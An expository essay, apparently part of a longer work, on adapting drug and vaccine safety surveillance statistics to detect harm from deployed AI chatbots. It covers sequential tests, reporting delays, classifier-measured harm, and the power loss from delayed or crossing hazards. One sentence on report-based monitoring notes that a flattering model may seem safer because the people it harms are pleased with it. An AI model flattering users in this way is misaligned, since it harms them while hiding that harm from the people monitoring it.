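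A British trial of these methods, described in workshop slides by Maro, Fireman and colleagues (2018), *Sequential and SequentialDesign*, found the same advantage. The slides come from Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's system for monitoring medical products. Andreia Leite tested for febrile seizures, a known side effect of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The Poisson test, which used rates from earlier years, signalled, but a version that compared each child's risk period with the same child's other days did not. The two tests had 73% and 63% power, respectively, to detect a doubled risk.

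### When the expected count is wrong

The Poisson test is faster because it treats the baseline as known, but it gives false alarms when the baseline is wrong. Suppose the developer monitors the running example for 26 weeks, with 260 expected events and a critical value of about 4.12. At the last look, 308 events trigger a signal. If the background rate has risen by 10% for reasons unrelated to the model, the chance of a false alarm at that look alone is about 10%, twice the limit for the whole study. If it has risen by 20%, the chance is about 60%. Drift this large is plausible, given how much the misbehaviour rates tracked by Williams and colleagues changed during the life of a single model.

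The baseline is also uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of past events. A conditional version of MaxSPRT allows for this uncertainty. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, say that analysts prefer it when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. A 26-week study at constant traffic would need 130 weeks of history to reach that threshold. Few AI models stay in service for two and a half years, so most developers would need the conditional version.

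Vaccine researchers generally treat a signal from a comparison with historical rates as a reason to investigate. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024) used monthly Poisson tests for 15 health outcomes in US children and describes the comparison as a rapid screening method with limited control for confounding. But Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 vaccine studies in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* and found that two thirds reported no further evaluation of their signals.

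### Frequent looks and early spending

In that review, 56% of the studies tested weekly and 28% monthly. Maro and colleagues show what frequent testing gains and costs in a design with equal groups, a hazard ratio of 2, a power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.05:

| | Look after every event | Four looks | Two looks | One look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum events, both groups | 112 | 92 | 84 | 78 |
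| Average events before a signal | 44.2 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 78 |

If the old model causes one harm event a week in its group, a new model that doubles the hazard brings the total across both groups to three a week. Testing after every event then gives a signal about two weeks sooner, on average, than testing four times. If the new model is no more harmful than the old one, there are only two events a week, and monitoring to the maximum takes ten weeks longer.

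This trade-off suits Sentinel. According to the slides, there is always a continuous design with a shorter expected time to signal than the best design with a few grouped looks. In *Continuous versus Group Sequential Analysis for Vaccine and Drug Safety Surveillance*, Silva and Kulldorff (2015) conclude that a surveillance system should get data as often as possible and test them on arrival. Trial statisticians give different advice because recruiting patients is expensive and a delayed signal affects only those in the trial. Once a product is on the market, extending surveillance costs little, but a delayed signal affects everyone who uses the product.

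AI developers also have many users outside any study, so the argument for speed applies to them. The argument that a study is easy to extend applies less well, because a developer that replaces its model every four months cannot add ten weeks whenever a test needs more data. Without the extra weeks, frequent looks reduce power.

The same priorities favour spending alpha early. Cook, Tiwari and colleagues (2011) report in *Sequential Testing Working Group Report* that safety studies most often use a flat, Pocock-like boundary. Maro and colleagues report that the spending function with the shortest expected time to signal is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening. Sentinel's pilot study used α√t, which spends half of alpha in the first quarter of the study, compared with 36% for the Pocock-type function. These comparisons assume that the excess risk is present from the start,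 so they don't show how much alpha to save for late harm.

With small counts, the developer should calculate boundaries from the Poisson distribution itself. Cook and colleagues warn that the normal approximation fails when events are rare and tests frequent. Suppose the first of four looks comes at 5 expected events out of 20, with an alpha of 0.05. The Pocock-type function allows a false alarm probability of 0.0179 at this look. The chance of 10 or more events is 0.0318, which exceeds that limit, and the chance of 11 or more is 0.0137, so the boundary is 11. The O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary is 16. MaxSPRT needs 13, but it could also have signaled after any earlier event. Using its critical values for weekly or monthly batches leaves part of the allowed false alarm rate unused. Early vaccine studies had this fault, which Silva and Kulldorff later corrected.

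All of these boundaries assume that a counted event stays in the data. Medical records change, and AI incident reviews will too, for example when a second reviewer overturns a confirmed harm. In simulations by Silva and Maro, the false alarm rate of a Poisson test rose from 0.048 to 0.085 when one counted event later proved false, and to 0.170 when three did. To correct for this, they set a stricter boundary that allows for a stated number of withdrawals. Allowing for three withdrawals kept the rate at 0.047 when three events were false. When no events were false, the test with the stricter boundary took an average of 23.4 events to signal a doubled risk, instead of 16.1.

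### Users with incomplete follow-up

Vaccine studies usually count events within a risk window after each dose, such as 42 days for Guillain–Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine. The count for people vaccinated by a given date is final only when the last window closes. For a harm that can take 26 weeks of chatbot use to develop, the equivalent wait would be half a year.

Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, avoid the wait by giving partial credit for partial follow-up. Their method is for clinical trials in which doctors want to know whether the share of patients harmed within a fixed window exceeds a tolerable level, p0. Most existing rules record only whether each patient was harmed within the window. TITE-Safety (the first word is short for "time-to-event") counts a patient who is halfway through the window, and so far unharmed, as half a patient. With D patients harmed and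 an effective sample size of n, one version of the test uses

Z = (D − n × p0) / √(n × p0 × (1 − p0))

Suppose a developer will tolerate harm to 1% of users within 12 weeks. So far 14 users have been harmed, 386 have finished the 12 weeks unharmed, and 600 are six weeks in and unharmed so far. The effective sample size is 14 + 386 + 300 = 700, the expected number of harmed users is 7, and Z is 2.66. The developer compares Z with a boundary for repeated looks, as before.

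In the simulations, TITE-Safety reduced the expected number of harmed patients by 20% or more compared with yes-or-no methods, and kept the false alarm rate near its intended level. It suits a staged rollout, in which users start at different times. But the partial credit assumes that harms occur evenly across the window. If a harm normally takes eight weeks of use to develop, a user in week six counts as half a user but has hardly been at risk. The expected number of harms is then too high, so a signal will come late.

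### Why reports are not harm rates

The methods so far assume that the developer counts harm events. Many developers will have only reports of harm, such as complaints, support tickets and news stories. The expected number of reports is a product of three things:

expected reports = user-weeks × hazard × chance that a harmed user reports it

Suppose 100,000 users face a hazard of one harm per 10,000 user-weeks, and one harmed user in five files a report. The developer should expect two reports a week. It then launches a new model together with a more visible report button, and now two harmed users in five file a report. After five weeks it has 20 reports against an expected 10, which gives an LLR of 3.86, enough for MaxSPRT with T = 20 to signal. The hazard has not changed, but a doubled hazard with the old button would also have produced 20 reports on average, so no test on the report count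 alone could distinguish the two cases.

A comparison group solves this problem if both groups have the same button, unless the model itself affects reporting. A model that tells upset users how to complain will seem more harmful than it is, while a flattering model may seem safer because the people it harms are pleased with it. A developer without a comparison group can at least track another kind of harm that the change could not plausibly affect. If reports of that harm double too, the likely cause is a change in reporting.

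Reporting delays cause different errors depending on how the developer dates the events. Suppose the new model in the running example immediately raises harm from 10 to 15 events a week, and every report arrives exactly six weeks after the harm. For the first six weeks, the developer receives 10 reports a week, all about the old model, and in week 7 the number rises to 15. If the developer plots reports by arrival date, it will look as if the new model took six weeks to start causing extra harm.

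Dating each event by when the harm happened removes that illusion but makes the most recent weeks look too safe. Suppose harm rises from 10 to 15 a week after week 12, and the developer looks at the end of week 16, when many reports are still to come:

| Week of harm | Harm events | Share reported so far | Reports so far | Expected, ignoring delay | Expected, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
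| 13 | 15 | 80% | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 14 | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 15 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 | 30% | 4.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | | 34.5 | 40 | 23 |

Without an adjustment, the new model seems about 14% safer than the old one. Scaling down the expected count gives 34.5/23, the true hazard ratio of 1.5. Vaccine programmes routinely make this correction. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026) describes monthly tests that multiply each expected count by the share of events that should have reached the database by the time of the test. The correction relies on past delays, so if reports start to arrive faster, the scaled-down expected count will be too low and the test may signal harm that isn't there.

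Waiting for reports also leaves a period with no evidence about outcomes, and indirect indicators are an unreliable substitute. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated such periods of 30 to 180 days with data on about 590,000 transactions. Indirect indicators always detected a change in the kinds of transaction coming in, but when the transactions looked the same and only their relation to fraud changed, the indicators missed it. Similarly, a new model could harm people who send the same prompts as before.

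### Sequential tests on individual reports

Reports can still support a conclusion about harm if the developer assumes a limit on how much reporting varies. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) test whether any group of people files a larger share of the reports than its share of the population. They run one test for each group, update it after every report, and divide the allowed false alarm rate among the groups.

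Their central quantity is the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of true harms. It includes mistaken reports, so it can exceed 1. For any group,

relative risk = (share of reports / share of population) × (overall report-to-incidence ratio / the group's own ratio)

The assumption is that the group's ratio is at most b times the overall ratio. If the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its risk is then at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

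The same reasoning works for comparing two models. If users of the new model file 1.75 times as many reports per user-week as users of the old one, and at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm, the hazard ratio is at least 1.4. Nobody can check the 1.25 from the reports alone, but a developer could estimate it by surveying a random sample of users about harms they did not report.

Dai and colleagues first applied their tests to reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. With 29 groups by age and sex, a β of 2 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, their preferred test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports,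 on 8 May. They chose myocarditis with hindsight, so the dates show how fast the test works when someone already knows what to look for.

The second application used real US mortgage decisions from 2019 but simulated the reports. The harm was refusing a loan to someone with a healthy level of debt relative to income. With β at 1.6, the preferred test needed about 1,700 to 4,200 reports on average to flag a group, depending on who was assumed to complain. The first group it flagged had a true relative risk between 1.71 and 1.82.

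A faster, approximate test did badly when the applicants in the worst financial shape complained most. It stopped after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. In that simulation, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the overall ratio, so the guaranteed minimum relative risk was 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6. A minimum below 1 is not evidence of extra harm. Because the method compares each group with the average, it also cannot detect a harm that rises equally for everyone.

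### Public incident databases

Dai and colleagues exclude public catalogues of AI accidents from their method because these mostly record single, prominent events. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well one such catalogue, the AI Incident Database, tracks real harm. The database collects incidents mainly from news coverage and had about 1,200 by October 2025. For self-driving cars, the researchers could compare it with an official record. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't.

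Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The two sources had the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

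Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covers incidents outside California, and some because months with zero to four incidents are hard to sort into six phases. Even so, nobody could run a useful sequential test on a series that follows the official collision count so loosely. Incidents were reported after an average of 170 days, which is longer than many AI models remain their company's newest.

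The mileage figures matter as much as the collision reports. The database's incident count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell, though not by a statistically significant amount. Without the mileage, nobody could have told whether driving had become safer or there was just less of it. A reporting duty for chatbots would likewise need to cover user-weeks as well as harms. The EU's AI Act has a chapter on surveillance after products reach the market, and two of its articles deal with reports from individuals. However, Dai and colleagues noted in February 2025 that such legislation had not yet taken full effect.

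### Harm measured by classifiers

A developer can avoid relying on reports by having a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, search conversations for signs of harm. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

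These figures include many users who would have been in distress without ChatGPT. They are also weekly prevalences, so they count everyone who shows signs in a week, including people who showed them the week before. A hazard counts only first harm events. Among a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If their episodes last ten weeks on average, about 150 are new each week, a rate of 1.5 per 10,000 user-weeks. If the episodes last one week, all 1,500 are new and the rate is ten times as high.

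A model that prolonged episodes from 10 to 15 weeks would eventually raise the prevalence by half without causing any new episodes. That may be a serious harm, but it is not an increase in the hazard. Prevalence counts are also unsuitable for MaxSPRT. The same people appear week after week, so the counts are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will raise too many false alarms. To estimate a hazard, a developer has to follow individual users over time.

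Classifier errors matter more when harm is rare. OpenAI points out that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For a classifier,

share flagged = true rate × share of harms caught + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose 0.10% of conversations are harmful, and the classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.07% of the rest. It flags 0.15% of all conversations, and nearly half of the flags are wrong. If the true harm rate rises by half, to 0.15%, the share flagged rises by only about 27%, to 0.19%, because the number of false positives barely changes.

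The flagged share would also reach 0.19% if only the false positive rate rose, from 0.07% to 0.11%. This could easily happen if the new model had a warmer style that the classifier mistook for encouraging dependence. A comparison group does not remove this error, because only the new model's conversations have the new style. Changes to the classifier cause similar errors in comparisons over time, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

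A few human labels can correct the classifier's average error. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many machine labels with a small, random, human-checked sample. Suppose a classifier flags 6% of 10,000 conversations as harmful. In a separate random sample of 500, human reviewers find 4% harmful and the classifier flags 5.6%. The classifier overestimates the rate in the sample by 1.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6 − 1.6 = 4.4%. The correction works however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. The method can also give the machine labels less weight when they have often disagreed with the human labels.

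The monitor then calculates a lower limit for the average harm rate since deployment, which stays valid however often anyone checks it. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit for the normal rate by more than a stated tolerance. The false alarm guarantee holds whatever the classifier's accuracy, but it requires random sampling and correct human labels. Correct labels are hard to get in mental health, where the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

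Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a small language model that answered questions, with one human-labelled and 15 machine-labelled answers at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 500 on average, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. These gains are modest, and the experiments generally allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, ten times the level in the running example. The average since deployment also rises slowly when harm appears late. In this test, the true average did not pass the permitted level until step 280, 80 steps after the questions became harder.

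For rare harms, the number of human labels limits the precision of the estimate. At a true harm rate of 0.10%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains about one that is harmful. The standard error from human labels alone is 0.10 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Adding unlimited machine labels from the classifier above, with the best possible weighting, reduces it only to about 0.08 points. Reviewers could learn more per label by checking a larger share of the flagged conversations and weighting the results accordingly, but they would still need a large sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many harms the classifier misses.

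## How a delayed harm weakens the logrank test

The detection times so far assume that the new model does extra harm from the first week. If the extra harm starts later, the logrank test loses power for two reasons. Fewer weeks of extra harm remain to observe, which would weaken any test. The logrank test also counts the harm events from before the onset, and those events don't show which model is worse.

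### The arithmetic of a late onset

Let θ be the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio after onset, D the total number of harm events in both groups, and f the post-onset share, the fraction of those events that occur after the delayed effect begins. As before, harms are rare and the groups are equal.

Before onset, each event is equally likely to fall in either group, so observed minus expected averages zero. After onset, an event falls in the new model's group with probability HR/(1 + HR), where HR is the hazard ratio. For a hazard ratio of 1.5 this is 0.6, which exceeds the expected half by 0.1. The excess is close to θ/4 unless the hazard ratio is extreme (here, 0.405/4 = 0.101). Every event adds about 1/4 to the variance, whenever it occurs. For the logrank test, therefore,

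expected Z = (fD × θ/4) / √(D/4) = θ × f × √D / 2

A test that ignored everything before onset would have the same numerator, but only fD events would add to its variance:

expected Z = (fD × θ/4) / √(fD/4) = θ × √(fD) / 2

Dividing the first result by the second shows that the logrank test keeps a fraction √f of the signal, because the events before onset add only noise.

When harm appears late, the most powerful weighted logrank test ignores events before the onset and weights all later events equally. *A Simulation-free Group Sequential Design with Max-combo Tests* (Wang, Luo and Zheng, 2019) cites the 1981 result behind this, in which the statistician David Schoenfeld showed that the most powerful weight at any time is proportional to the log hazard ratio at that time. A developer would have to know the onset in advance to use this test, so it serves here as a benchmark.

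By the same formulas, if detecting harm that begins at once requires N events for a given power, the best test for delayed harm requires N/f and the logrank test requires N/f². When half the events come after onset, the best test needs twice as many events and the logrank test four times as many. The first doubling is unavoidable because only half the events are informative, and the logrank test doubles the number again because it also counts the uninformative events before onset.

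### The running example at week 26

The table assumes a single look at week 26 with a threshold of 1.96.

| Harm begins | Total events | Post-onset share | Expected Z, logrank | Power | Expected Z, ignoring events before onset | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 650 | 1 | 5.10 | over 99.9% | 5.10 | over 99.9% |
| After 12 weeks | 590 | 0.59 | 70/√590 = 2.88 | 82% | 70/√350 = 3.74 | 96% |
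| After 18 weeks | 560 | 0.36 | 40/√560 = 1.69 | 39% | 40/√200 = 2.83 | 81% |

With a 12-week delay, the logrank test is still a reasonable choice. With an 18-week delay, it misses the harm three times in five, while the best test would miss it only once in five. Most of the lost signal is due to the delay itself, which lowers expected Z from 5.10 to 2.83 because only eight weeks of extra harm have occurred. The logrank test lowers it further, to 1.69, because it includes the first 18 weeks, when there was no extra harm.

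These figures assume that the hazard ratio jumps to 1.5 all at once. If it climbed steadily from 1 at week 12 to 1.5 at week 26, the new model would cause 35 extra events instead of 70, and the logrank test's power would be about 32%.

### Published checks

Most research on this problem concerns cancer immunotherapies, which can take months to work. Their delayed effect is a benefit, but the arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed. *Properties of the weighted log-rank test in the design of confirmatory studies* (Jiménez, Stalbovskaya and Jones, 2018) calculates how many events the logrank test needs for 90% power in a 25-month trial. The drug's hazard ratio after onset is 0.667, the reciprocal of 1.5. The post-onset shares in the table follow from the trial's hazards and enrolment schedule.

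| Delay (months) | Post-onset share | Events needed by the 1/f² rule | Events needed, Jiménez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 258 | 258 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 352 | 359 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 483 | 492 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 669 | 686 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 939 | 986 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1,336 | 1,436 |

The simple rule comes within 7% of the detailed calculation, and its small error makes the logrank test look slightly better than it is.

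*Quantifying treatment differences in confirmatory trials under non-proportional hazards* (Jiménez, 2019) simulated the same trial, kept at 258 events, and found that a two-month delay cut its power from 90% to 67%, compared with 66% from the formula. *Statistical issues and challenges in immuno-oncology* (Chen, 2013) simulated a larger trial with a weaker drug, and a three-month delay cut power from 90% to 70%. *A Bayesian Optimal Phase II Design for Randomized Immunotherapy Trials* (2025) compares the logrank test with a test that ignores events before the true onset. Over a range of delays, the logrank test had 40–51% power and the other test 71–77%.

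### More users or more weeks

A developer can make up for the lost power by studying more users. If the study still ends at week 26, the logrank test needs about 730 events for 90% power with the 12-week delay and about 2,000 with the 18-week delay. Reaching those totals takes 1.2 and 3.6 times as many users as in the running example. Jiménez considers such increases unrealistic for cancer trials with medium or long delays, because patients are scarce and expensive to recruit. A company with millions of users can enlarge its groups much more easily.

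The other remedy is to wait. If the harm persists, longer follow-up adds extra harm and also raises the post-onset share. In the 18-week case, s weeks after onset,

expected Z = 5s / √(360 + 25s)

For 80% power, expected Z must reach 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which happens when s is 15.3, early in week 34. The test that ignored the first 18 weeks would reach 2.80 just before week 26. The logrank test therefore takes about seven weeks longer, during which the new model harms about 37 more users in the study than the old one would have. As s grows, the 360 early events matter less, and the two tests converge.

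*Non-proportional hazards in immuno-oncology* (2020) suggests planning for a delay by designing the trial as if the effect were immediate, simulating it with more realistic hazards, and then adjusting the number of patients or the length of follow-up until the power is high enough. A developer could do the same for several possible onset times.

### When waiting does not help

The logrank test has little power if the study ends soon after the extra harm begins. If the developer stops at week 20, two weeks after the harm begins, the expected Z is 10/√410 = 0.49 and the power is 7%. Even the best test would have only 29% power. Reaching 80% with the logrank test would take about 32 times as many users. If the developer replaces the model in week 17, nobody in the study has yet faced the extra harm, so adding users would not help detect it.

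The harm may also fade. Suppose it starts after 12 weeks, lasts eight weeks and then stops, perhaps because users have learned to be careful. The logrank test has 48% power at week 20, when the gap between the groups reaches 40 events. The gap then stops growing while ordinary harm events keep arriving, so power falls to 39% at week 26 and 23% at week 52. In cancer trials, the difference often shrinks because control patients start taking the new drug. Bowden, Seaman and colleagues (2015), in *Gaining power and precision by using model–based weights*, warn that the logrank test can have low power when many patients switch. The equivalent for an AI company would be moving the comparison group to the new model before the study ends.

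The test has a less obvious problem if nearly all the harm falls on a few vulnerable users. Each user leaves the comparison after their first harm event, so the more harmful model runs out of vulnerable users sooner. Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles.

Suppose that only 400 of the 100,000 users in each group can come to harm. Under the old model, their hazard is 2.5% a week, which gives the usual 10 events in the first week. Under the new model, it rises to 3.75% after week 12. By week 26, about 209 of these users are still unharmed in the old model's group, but only 175 in the new model's. The hazard ratio between the whole groups has fallen from 1.5 to 1.26, although it is still 1.5 for each vulnerable user who remains unharmed. The logrank test has 38% power at week 26, instead of 82%. Its power peaks at about 46% in week 38 and then declines. After week 44, the new model's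 group has fewer harm events per week than the old model's, so a developer who looked only at recent weeks would think the new model was safer.

Statisticians disagree about how much depletion matters in practice. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical trial in which a drug halves the hazard both for patients with other illnesses and for those without. The hazard ratio for all patients together still drifts away from 0.5, because the sicker patients die faster without the drug, but it reaches only about 0.51 by the fifth year.

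The hazard ratio drifted much more in a trial of hormone therapy after menopause. For heart disease, it fell from 1.81 in the first year to about 0.70 after six years, and the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán used the trial to illustrate depletion in a 2010 commentary. Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*. They simulated trials of the same size with a constant true hazard ratio of 1.81 and a hidden vulnerability that multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of 6,000 simulated trials produced an overall hazard ratio as low as the real trial's 1.24, and none produced 0.70 in the final period. They suggest that the true effect changed over time, and note that 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them.

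Abrahamowicz and colleagues also found that depletion causes little bias when fewer than 15% of participants have events, even if vulnerable people face ten times the usual hazard. Harm from a deployed model will usually be far rarer than that, so depletion should cause little bias if the risk is spread fairly widely. But in the example with 400 vulnerable users, only about 0.2% of all users come to harm by week 26, and depletion still removes more than half of the test's power. A developer can ignore depletion only if harm is rare among the vulnerable users themselves.

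### The average hazard ratio

When the hazard ratio changes over time, a single estimate of it is an average. Zhao and colleagues define the average hazard ratio by averaging the log hazard ratios of successive periods, weighted by each period's expected number of events, and exponentiating the result. With a delayed onset, the log hazard ratio is 0 for a share 1 − f of the events and θ for the rest, so the average log hazard ratio is fθ. In the running example, the average hazard ratio is 1.5^f. Expected Z is √D times half the log of the average hazard ratio, as before.

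Because f grows with follow-up, the same harm gives a different estimate at each look. With a 12-week delay:

| Week of look | Total events | Post-onset share | Average hazard ratio | Expected Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 16 | 340 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 440 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.91 |
| 26 | 590 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 2.88 |
| 52 | 1,240 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 5.68 |

Someone reading the estimates in order might think the model was getting steadily worse, even though the hazard ratio has been 1.5 since week 12. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example with a drug that has no effect for four months and a hazard ratio of 0.6 after that. At looks after 12, 20, 28 and 36 months, the average hazard ratio is 0.84, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.68. Even after three years, this average understates the benefit to patients who are past the fourth month.

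A delay weakens the test most at early looks, because the smallest share of events has occurred after the effect began. In Chen's simulations, a look after half the planned events had a 25% chance of stopping the trial for benefit when the drug worked at once, but only a 6% chance when its effect was delayed by three months.

The estimated hazard ratio also depends on how long people stay in the study. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized* (2022) explains that when people leave over time, the estimate from a Cox model, the usual regression method for estimating hazard ratios, moves towards the hazard ratio at early times. This happens even if their reasons for leaving have nothing to do with the outcome. Two companies with equally harmful models could therefore report different hazard ratios if one company's users leave sooner.

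Qian, Tian and Uno (2026), in *Parametric inference for the average hazard approach in time-to-event analysis*, use the average hazard, an alternative that avoids this dependence. It is the probability of an event within a fixed window, divided by the average event-free time in that window. In the running example with a 12-week delay, the average hazard over 26 weeks is about 1.27 per 10,000 user-weeks for the new model and 1.00 for the old. If departures are unrelated to harm, these figures do not depend on when users leave, but the estimates become unreliable if few users remain near the end of the window.

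The ratio of the two is still 1.27, because the window includes the 12 harmless weeks. To estimate the hazard ratio that long-term users now face, the developer has to analyze the later weeks separately. Weeks 13 to 26 have 210 expected events under the new model and 140 under the old, so their ratio is the correct 1.5. The developer should choose this period before seeing the data, because the worst-looking stretch of any study will suggest harm by chance.

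### False alarms when harm grows under both models

A delay does not raise the logrank test's false alarm rate. In a million simulated trials with equal hazards, Zhao and colleagues found the intended rate of 2.5%.

The same is true if harm rises late under both models, for example because people take time to become dependent on any chatbot. Jiménez simulated trials in which both groups' hazards changed at the same time, and the false alarm rate again stayed at its intended level.

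### Crossing hazards

A delay adds noise to the logrank test, but an early benefit weakens the test more because it offsets part of the later harm. Suppose the old model causes 10 harm events a week, while the new model causes 8 a week for the first 12 weeks and 15 a week after that. The new model might comfort new users at first but later make some of them dependent. It causes 24 fewer events than the old model in the first 12 weeks, so its excess by week 26 is 46 events, instead of the 70 it would be if the early rates were equal. Expected Z falls from 2.88 to 1.93, and power falls from 82% to 49%.

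Statisticians call this pattern crossing hazards, because the hazard ratio starts on one side of 1 and ends on the other. A large enough early benefit cancels the later harm completely. If the new model causes 5 events a week for 13 weeks and 15 a week for the next 13, both groups have 260 events at week 26 and expected Z is zero. A larger study would not help, since the two totals would still be equal on average. The expected Z of zero correctly reflects the equal harm so far, but from then on the new model harms five more users than the old one every week. If the developer keeps the study running, power reaches 80% in week 44.

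The greater danger is stopping early. At week 13 of the same example, the new model has 65 events against 130 for the old one, and Z is −4.7. The developer would then have strong evidence that the new model had been safer so far, and might move everyone to it just as the harm began.

The average hazard ratio can also hide a delayed harm. Jiménez simulated a drug that cut the hazard by a third for 12 months and then raised it by half. The estimated hazard ratio for the whole trial was 0.75, which looks like a clear benefit, although patients who survived the first year were worse off on the drug.

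Real harms can follow this pattern. The hormone trial also tracked breast cancer, and *Bias in Observational Studies* gives the counts for women who had not taken hormones before the trial. In the first three years, the hormone group had 41 cancers and the placebo group had 55. In the next three years, the hormone group had 100 and the placebo group had 66. Over all six years, the hazard ratio was only 1.10.

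## Weighted logrank tests and the hormone trial that used them

If harm events from before the onset only add noise, a test for late harm should count them for less. A weighted logrank test multiplies each event's observed minus expected count by a weight, w, before adding up:

Z = Σw(O − E) / √Σw²V

The weights are squared in the denominator because multiplying a quantity by w multiplies its variance by w². Multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves Z unchanged, so only the relative weights matter. Equal weights give the ordinary logrank test.

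Schoenfeld showed that a weighted logrank test has the most power when its weights are proportional to the log hazard ratio over time. Nobody monitoring a new model knows how that ratio will change, so choosing the weights requires guessing when harm will appear.

When harms are rare and the groups equal, a short formula gives the cost of a bad bet. Let θ be the true log hazard ratio at the time of each event, and let the sums run over all events:

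expected Z = best possible expected Z × Σwθ / √(Σw² × Σθ²)

The last factor is 1 when the weights are proportional to θ and smaller otherwise. If the weights rise in proportion to the number of events so far but the harm is immediate and constant, the factor is √3/2, or about 0.87. Its square is 0.75, so the weighted test needs a third more events than the logrank test for the same power.

### Four ways to set the weights

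The best-known weights are Fleming and Harrington's, written FH(ρ,γ) and equal to S^ρ × (1 − S)^γ, where S is the pooled share of users still free of harm. A larger ρ gives more weight to early events, and a larger γ gives more to late ones. FH(0,0) is the ordinary logrank test. FH(0,1) gives the first event a weight of zero and each later event a larger weight than the one before. FH(1,1) gives the most weight to events that occur when about half of the users have had one. *Flexibly Monitoring Group Sequential Survival Trials* (Brummel and Gillen, 2014) mentions a trial of the prostate cancer drug atrasentan that used FH(1,1) because an earlier study had suggested that the drug took time to work.

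A cruder scheme, the benchmark in the previous section, gives events no weight until a set time and full weight afterwards. It discards evidence if harm begins before then.

A linear ramp is a compromise between the two. The weight starts at zero, rises steadily with time since exposure began, and stays at 1 from a chosen time onwards. The hormone trial below used a linear ramp, as did the National Lung Screening Trial, where it lasted four years (Izmirlian, 2011, *Estimation of the relative risk following group sequential procedure*).

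Magirr and Burman (2018), in *Modestly weighted logrank tests*, propose a milder weight, 1/S(min(t, t*)), which starts at 1, grows as S falls, and stops growing at a chosen time t*. In one of their simulations, half of the patients in the control group died within 15 months, and t* was 18 months. By month 18 about half of all patients had died, so late deaths counted roughly twice as much as the first ones. The modest weights raised power from 70% to 80% when the drug's effect began after six months, and lowered it from 77% to 75% when the effect was immediate.

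Zhao and colleagues compared several of these schemes in a simulated trial of 698 patients. In every scenario below, the drug raised two-year survival from 25% to 35%, so the longer it took to start working, the stronger its effect was afterwards.

| Test | Power, proportional hazards | Power, 3-month delay | Power, 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logrank | 88% | 80% | 72% |
| FH(0,0.5) | 84% | 87% | 85% |
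| Modest weights, t* of 12 months | 87% | 85% | 83% |
| No weight for 3 months | 80% | 89% | 83% |

The test that left out the first three months did best when the delay was exactly three months and worst when there was no delay. The modest weights don't work for rare harms, but they look like the safest choice here because they were never more than four percentage points behind the best test in the table.

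### What happens to the weights when harm is rare

In cancer trials, S often falls below one half. In the running example, with 100,000 users in each group and a 12-week delay, there are only 590 harm events among the 200,000 users by week 26, so S falls only from 1 to 0.997. Even if t* is as late as week 26, the modest weights rise only from 1 to 1.003. The expected Z rises from 2.882 to 2.884, so the test is almost the same as the ordinary logrank test.

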